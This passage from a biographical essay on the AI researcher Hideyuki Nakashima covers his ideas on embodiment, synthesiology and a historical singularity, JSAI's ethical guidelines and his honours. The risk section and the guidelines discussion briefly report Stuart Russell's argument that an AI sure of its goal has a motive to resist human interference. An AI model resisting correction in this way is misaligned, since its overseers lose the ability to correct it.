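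In a smaller point on the slides, under the heading of commonsense reasoning, Nakashima suggested letting deep learning jump to a conclusion by association and then using logic to check it. Some of the most advanced AI mathematics now follows this pattern. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, using a neural network to propose proof steps and the proof-checking language Lean to verify them. AlphaProof also learned partly from its own attempts at proofs, which offers a way around the limit Nakashima described in 2019, that learning from past data can fill gaps between known cases but can hardly go beyond them.

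In 2013 Nakashima claimed that knowledge without a body is unthinkable, but he made a partial exception for mathematics. He described a program that only derives new theorems as a kind of "pure intelligence", so mathematical programs are not much of a problem for his claim. Chatbots are a harder case because they learned largely from text and can discuss receipts and rubbish sensibly. His best reply is that people with bodies wrote the text.

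### Does AI set its own problems?

In Nagoya, Nakashima asked whether AI would surpass people, as in *The Terminator*. He said it already had in chess, shogi and Go, but that even the best systems only solved problems somebody had given them. None came up with its own problems to work on, and none could learn about its own knowledge and reasoning. He called these systems "isolated intelligence", cut off from their environment.

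The systems of 2026 are not isolated in that way. An AI agent that writes a program usually runs it to see whether it works, much as the climber tests the stone. Agents also set themselves smaller problems. An agent asked to fix a bug may decide to first write a test that reproduces it.

Nobody assigns the agent those smaller problems, so it does somewhat more than Nakashima described. He could fairly reply that they all serve a task somebody gave the agent, and a scientist who becomes curious about something without being assigned it does more than that. But much human problem-finding also starts from a goal that somebody else has set, so the gap that this reply leaves between people and AI is smaller than it looked in 2017.

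### A science of making things

Nakashima also argues that AI needs a different method from natural science. *Methodology and a discipline for synthetic research* (Nakashima, 2009) calls this method "synthesiology", the study of how to put things together. Natural scientists take existing things apart and study them from outside, but AI researchers are trying to make something that does not exist yet, so they can't know beforehand what its parts are.

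Nakashima, in *EVOLUTION-THEORETIC APPROACH TO SYNTHETIC STUDY OF INTELLIGENCE* (2011), used early aircraft to explain the resulting loop:

1. The designer starts with a vague goal, such as a machine that flies.
2. The designer builds something meant to achieve it.
3. The machine meets wind, humidity and other things the designer does not control.
4. The designer analyses what happened.
5. The designer picks out the factors that matter, revises the design and perhaps the goal, and starts again.

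Analysis is the fourth step in this method. Aerodynamics developed as a science at this step, and later designers used it as a tool. The researcher is part of the loop, because what gets built next depends on what the researcher noticed. The method fits Nakashima's own practice fairly well. One of his papers on the Hakodate transport system, listed in his university profile, is titled *One Cycle of Smart Access Vehicle Service Development*.

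He made two stronger claims that are harder to accept. The first is that evolution, meaning random variation followed by selection, is the only general way to run the loop. In 2009 he acknowledged that this was difficult to prove, but by 2011 he wrote that there were "no better almighty alternatives". He set aside methods that improve a design step by step, because they can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Yet deep learning trains networks this way, adjusting millions of numbers in whichever direction reduces the error, and it has produced far more capable systems than artificial evolution has. His argument applies better to the researchers, who do try many designs and keep the few that succeed.

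Nakashima also claims that Japanese people are well placed to develop the method. He starts from the opening of Yasunari Kawabata's novel *Snow Country*. In Japanese the sentence has no stated subject, and readers asked to draw the scene drew it from a seat on the train. Readers of the English translation, "The train came out of the long tunnel", drew the train from above. Nakashima takes this as a sign that Japanese puts the speaker inside events, where a builder also has to be. The drawings are evidence of how people picture a sentence, but little evidence of how they do research. His favourite example of the loop in practice is agile software development, in which programmers release early versions and revise them quickly. Its best-known manifesto came out of a meeting in Utah, so the example does little to support the claim of a Japanese advantage.

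### The shortening stages of society

Nakashima divides history into hunting, farming, industrial and information societies, with a fifth to come, which he calls "human society" and associates with values and services. The same scheme underlies "Society 5.0", a Japanese government slogan. Hatoyama's paper on schooling, *新しい社会（Society5.0）を創造する学校教育に関する考察*, gives around 2030 as the expected date for the fifth stage.

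He links the middle three stages to the control of matter, energy and information, which he regards as three aspects of one thing because each converts into the next. He cites Einstein's E = mc² for matter and energy, and Claude Shannon's channel capacity formula, C = W log₂(1 + S/N), for energy and information, where W is the bandwidth and S/N the signal-to-noise ratio. The parallel is loose, because mass converts to energy at a fixed rate but the information gained from extra signal power varies. A 3,000-hertz line with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits a second, and doubling the signal's power adds only about 3,000.

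The stages get shorter, and Nakashima concludes that they are heading for a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Shirai put question marks in his report against two of the lengths:

| Society | Nakashima | Shirai's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | millions of years | tens of thousands? |
| Farming | tens of thousands | thousands? |
| Industrial | hundreds | |
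| Information | tens | |

The slides have the same figures, so Shirai had not misheard. Nakashima's number for hunting is reasonable if the count starts with early human ancestors, but Shirai's is too low even for *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, which is between the two suggested figures.

To test the argument, take "several" to mean three throughout. Nakashima's stages then last 3,000,000, 30,000, 300 and 30 years. Each of the first two steps divides the length by 100 and the last divides it by 10. Shirai's version runs 30,000, 3,000, 300 and 30, which is a perfect geometric series. If later stages keep shrinking tenfold, the time left after the information society is

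3 + 0.3 + 0.03 + … = 3 / (1 − 1/10) = 3⅓ years

Infinitely many stages fit into 40 months. New stages then arrive at a rate roughly proportional to 1 divided by the time remaining, which explains why Nakashima illustrated the singularity with the curve y = 1/x. Shirai's corrections make the pattern neater but don't change the 40-month total, which depends only on the length of the last stage and the ratio between successive stages. If the stages shrink a hundredfold instead, as Nakashima's earlier ones do, the remaining time falls to less than four months.

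The trouble is where to draw the lines. If the last two stages lasted a and b years, and the same ratio continues, the time remaining is b² / (a − b). Suppose the industrial age began in 1760 and the information age ended with Nakashima's lecture in 2017. The answer then depends on which invention started the information age:

| Start of the information age | a | b | Years left | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
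| 1945, electronic computers | 185 | 72 | 46 | 2063 |
| 1971, the microprocessor | 211 | 46 | 13 | 2030 |
| 1990, the World Wide Web | 230 | 27 | 3.6 | late 2020 |

All three starting points are defensible, but they give end dates more than 40 years apart. The result also depends on the assumption that the information age was over in 2017. If it began in 1990 and lasted until 2026, the last date moves from 2020 to about 2033, and a prediction whose date keeps getting later as time passes is not much use.

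Nakashima's slides also contain a better picture of progress, a chain of S-shaped curves in which each technology takes off, levels off and gives way to the next. If each curve lasts about as long as the one before and climbs ten times as high, overall growth is exponential, which is very fast but never becomes infinite.

The better-known argument for a singularity does not depend on stages of history or on how long the Stone Age lasted, so none of this affects it. Nakashima says people who fear a singularity assume that computers will exceed the brain in processing power and that people can write a program cleverer than themselves. Such a program could write a cleverer one, and so on. Whether that happens depends on facts about AI research.

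### Work, capitalism and democracy

Nakashima told the Nagoya audience that AI would help create a society where people can live without jobs. Self-driving vehicles and similar machines would take over tasks that people don't need to do themselves, leaving them more time for creative work. AI would also act as an "intelligence booster" for people who work with it. He compared its likely effect on companies and society to that of the smartphone, and thought it might even reform capitalism and democracy.

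In Tokyo he had compared a worker to an atom, with deep expertise as the nucleus and wider interests as a cloud that bonds with other people's to form molecules. He argued that AI is good at deep expertise, while people are good at forming those bonds, which takes breadth and a sense of design. He asked whether schools were teaching only what AI does well.

Machines that do the work can free people from jobs only if people still have an income, and neither the slides nor Shirai's report proposes a way to provide one. Experience in the United States suggests that this won't happen on its own. Workers' share of national income there has fallen since about 2000, even though output per worker has kept growing.

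That decline began long before modern AI, and economists also blame trade and the growing power of large companies. Japan, with its ageing population, has more reason to welcome machines that replace workers. Still, a young person who could not get a first office job because of AI would not have the kind of free time Nakashima had in mind. His best answer would be that he expected capitalism itself to change, and that workers' falling share is a reason to change it. That would make his forecast a political programme, and its hardest part has not been written yet.

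### Generative AI, risk and regulation

Nakashima has kept speaking about these subjects since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. NII lists a dozen of his talks for 2023, including one on how AI will change life and work, one on education in the age of Society 5.0, and one at Bina Nusantara University in Indonesia on the ethics of AI research and education. None of the titles mentions generative AI or regulation, so they cannot show whether the new systems changed his views or what rules, if any, he would want for them.

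Nakashima comes closest to giving a view on risk in his 2019 article. He mentions the argument of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that people should teach AI human values and also teach it that it can never fully understand them. Russell reasons that a machine sure of its goal has a motive to resist interference, whereas one unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. Nakashima reports the idea in one sentence without developing it, although it fits his definition of intelligence, because a machine that serves people without fully knowing their wishes must always act on insufficient information.

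## Learned societies, the JSAI ethics work and honours

In 2017, JSAI adopted ethical guidelines that cover AI as well as the people who build it. Nakashima mentioned Russell's idea of teaching values to machines in a 2019 article. He has served on JSAI's board and is one of its fellows, but he is not among the ethics committee members it named in 2016.

### Board member and fellow of JSAI

JSAI dates from July 1986, when its first president took office. It holds an annual conference, publishes a magazine and a research journal, supports special interest groups and gives awards. It was fairly small before the current AI boom. It had 2,649 regular members and 408 student members in the 2008 financial year, slightly fewer than the year before, according to its annual report, *平成 20 年度事業報告書*. The 2008 conference, in Asahikawa, drew 645 people.

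On 24 June 1988, JSAI gave Nakashima its paper award for the 1987 financial year for his article on common-sense reasoning with multiple worlds. The society was not yet two years old, so his paper must have been one of the first it honoured. He later joined the board, though Sapporo City University's profile gives no date. He never became its president, unlike his AIUEO friends Hori (2008–2010) and Matsubara (2014–2016).

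JSAI introduced the title of fellow for its 20th anniversary and named 11 people in the first year, according to its *平成 18 年度事業報告書*. Under the rules on JSAI's *Fellow* page, a candidate needs five years of membership and a nomination from someone who has been a member for at least ten. In March 2009 the selection committee accepted all three nominees, Nakashima, Riichiro Mizoguchi and Hiroshi Motoda. Hori chaired the board meeting that confirmed them. The English list of fellows spells Nakashima's name "Hideyuki Nakajima", another reading of the same characters, but the Japanese report identifies him by name and university.

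JSAI had named only 24 fellows by 2023, so three acceptances out of three don't show that the title is easy to get. Fifteen of the fellows had been president of the society, including its first ten presidents. Nakashima is one of the nine who had not. The criteria include work for JSAI as well as scientific achievement.

### Other societies and funding programmes

Nakashima was also vice president of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) and chaired its editorial committee. IPSJ, which covers the whole of computing, began in April 1960, about 25 years before JSAI. It publishes journals, runs conferences, promotes technical standards and represents Japan in international computing bodies. In its report for the 2008 financial year, IPSJ described itself as one of the largest societies in its field in Japan, but said its membership had fallen every year since 1991.

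Nakashima was president of the Japanese Cognitive Science Society from 2003 to 2004. The society brings together psychologists, linguists, AI researchers and others who study how the mind works. Of his offices, this is perhaps the closest to his original reason for taking up AI.

His main international work was on agents, the subject of his research at ETL in the 1990s. From 1999 to 2004 he sat on the board of an international foundation for multi-agent systems, which supported the field's conferences. In 2000 he was programme co-chair of one of these, ICMAS, and in 2006 he was general co-chair of its successor, AAMAS, the main international meeting on agents. His university hosted the 2006 conference in Hakodate, two years into his presidency.

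According to the profile, he has chaired the steering committee of PRICAI, an AI conference for the countries around the Pacific, since 2016. Different people organise it each time, and the committee chooses the hosts and oversees their plans.

In two of his former posts, Nakashima helped choose which younger people received funding for their work, and then advised them. He was a project manager in the Mitou software programme, through which a government agency funds individual programmers with unusual ideas, and a research supervisor in PRESTO (さきがけ), a national scheme for individual scientists. These posts may have had more effect on Japanese computing than a seat on a society's board, but that depends on whom he picked, and the profile does not name anyone.

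The profile also lists him as a former board member of the Society for Serviceology and as editor of its journal. He is a member of the Engineering Academy of Japan and an associate member of the Science Council of Japan, which advises the government on behalf of scientists. He chairs a consortium at the research institute RIKEN on predicting and preventing frailty, a subject related to his work on older people in Sapporo.

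### How JSAI wrote its ethical guidelines

JSAI had a director responsible for ethics as early as June 2007, when Fumihiro Maruyama of Fujitsu Laboratories joined the board. The later ethics committee had a wider mission, which it described in a June 2016 presentation as clarifying AI's good and bad effects on society and discussing them with the public.

The slides list nine members. Six were academics: Toyoaki Nishida, Koichi Hori, Hideaki Takeda, Hiromitsu Hattori, Yutaka Matsuo and Arisa Ema. The others were the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase, the business consultant Makoto Shiono and the science writer Katsue Nagakura. Hori is the only one of the nine known to have belonged to AIUEO.

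The committee worried that someone outside AI research would respond to the boom with hasty rules, something like "three principles of AI". Experts disagreed about what AI was and how fast it would advance, and the members feared that such rules would become a political or marketing tool. They thought researchers would need to speak publicly themselves to prevent this, so they drafted a code for researchers as something definite that people could argue about.

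The steps, as dated on JSAI's ethics pages, were as follows:

1. The committee opened its website on 6 June 2016 and published a draft code of ethics for AI researchers the next day.
2. It held a public debate at that year's JSAI conference and posted the slides on 9 June.
3. On 30 June it published a report of the debate, with answers to comments it had collected from the audience.
4. On 28 February 2017 JSAI announced that its board had approved the final text, now called "ethical guidelines" instead of a code.

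### What the guidelines ask

The guidelines have a preamble and nine articles:

1. Members contribute to peace, safety, welfare and the public interest, and respect human rights and cultural diversity.
2. They obey laws and agreements, and do not use AI with the intention of harming others, directly or indirectly.
3. They respect privacy and handle personal data properly.
4. They avoid discrimination when they develop AI and try to make it available to everyone on equal terms.
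5. They pay attention to safety and control, and try to give users adequate information and warnings.
6. They make no false or unclear claims, and explain the limits and problems of the AI they develop.
7. They check the results of their work and warn society of possible dangers. They also try to prevent misuse, and to protect people who report it.
8. They listen to the public, keep improving their own abilities and help others who want to do the same.
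9. AI must be able to follow the guidelines as members do if it is to become a member of society or something close to one.

Under article 7, members "must" warn society of dangers, but they only have to try to protect whistleblowers. Article 2 depends on intention and the text never mentions weapons, so members who work on military systems have to decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

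The guidelines also set no penalties, so they serve mainly as a public statement of what researchers think they owe other people. The preamble says that members will try to act on them, and the closing lines leave questions of interpretation to a committee and the board. JSAI does expel members for other reasons, and it removed 77 at the end of the 2008 financial year, 50 of them for unpaid fees.

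Article 9 is unusual because it sets a condition for some future AI and places no duty on present programs. It does not say who would decide whether an AI had met the condition. Some of the other articles, such as those on privacy and honesty, would transfer easily to a machine. Article 8 fits less well, because an AI that kept improving its own abilities could become harder to control, and control is one of the aims of article 5. The list also has no direct counterpart to Russell's proposal that a machine should let people correct it. Such a rule was less necessary in a code for human professionals, who already answer to employers and courts.

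### The 2017 debate

The committee held another public debate on 24 May 2017, at JSAI's conference in Nagoya. About half the audience were not members of the society, according to JSAI's detailed report of the event, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」（2017/5/24）* (2017). All nine members from the 2016 list took part, seven as panellists and two as moderators. The other panellists were Hiroshi Yamakawa, Satoshi Kurihara and Danit Gal, who came from an ethics initiative of the engineering association IEEE.

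Ema began by distinguishing three subjects that people often confuse. The ethics of researchers covers misconduct and social responsibility in any science. "AI ethics" covers how people should develop and govern AI, and its effects on society. "Ethical AI" means machines that behave morally. Ema placed the JSAI guidelines mainly in the first category, though article 9 clearly belongs in the third.

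By then, other organisations had also published guidance on AI ethics. IEEE released the first version of the 138-page *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in January 2017. Both covered AI ethics more broadly than JSAI's guidelines did. The panel compared JSAI's guidelines with the IEEE document and agreed that the two groups would keep working together.

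The ethics work continued after that. In June 2021 a Hokkaido University researcher announced in the university's *JSAI Board of Directors* (2021) that they had joined the board as director of ethics and would work with the committee.

Nakashima is not named among the panellists or moderators of the 2017 debate, and there is no record that he helped draft the guidelines. They apply to him as a member, and he had worked on privacy, one of their subjects, long before, when Cyber Assist tried to build it into its devices. His clearest link to AI ethics is his 2023 talk at Bina Nusantara University. Its title in NII's list, "Artificial Intelligence: Ethics on Research and Education", suggests that it was mostly about the conduct of researchers, Ema's first subject.

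### Prizes and honours

| Date | Honour | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | IPSJ paper award | Prolog/KR |
| January 1986 | IPSJ Yamauchi Prize | Uranus |
| March 1987 | IPSJ award for promising research | Time and problem solving with multiple worlds |
| November 1987 | Motooka Prize | Research on Prolog and development of Uranus |
| June 1988 | JSAI paper award | Common-sense reasoning with multiple worlds |
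| January 1993 | IPSJ Yamauchi Prize | Model of conversation between agents |
| May 1993 | Japanese Cognitive Science Society paper award | Computer model of language acquisition |
| 1997 | ETL achievement award | Cooperative architecture |
| March 2009 | JSAI fellow | Contributions to AI |
| August 2016 | Hakodate city merit award | Running the university and work with the community |
| By February 2017 | Honorary president, Future University Hakodate | |

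The profile lists the research prizes and his fellowships of IPSJ, the Japanese Cognitive Science Society and the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology. It gives no dates for the fellowships.

Five of Nakashima's eight research prizes came within 37 months, all for Prolog/KR, Uranus or the multiple-world mechanism. Specialists in three separate organisations thought well of this work while it was new, which is better evidence of its standing than the 1997 award from his own employer. The prizes don't show that many people went on to use the languages.

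The Motooka Prize commemorates Tohru Moto-oka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the committee that planned the Fifth Generation project. The award suggests that people who had known Moto-oka valued Nakashima's work on Prolog, but it came too late to be much evidence for Shirai's claim that Nakashima's thesis influenced the project.

The profile lists no research prize after 1997, and so none for Cyber Assist or the Smart Access Vehicle. This may be partly because he spent most of those years running institutions. Both projects were also meant to change how a service works in practice, which is harder for a learned society to judge than a paper.

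His later honours are mostly for leadership. Shirai, reporting on the February 2017 lecture, calls him honorary president of Future University Hakodate, less than a year after he stepped down as president. In August 2016 Hakodate's city bulletin announced that he was one of three people to receive the city's merit award that year. The city credited him with raising the standard of teaching, making the university better known, and arranging for students to learn with local people and companies. The city is also a part-owner of the university, so it was partly thanking him as his former employer.
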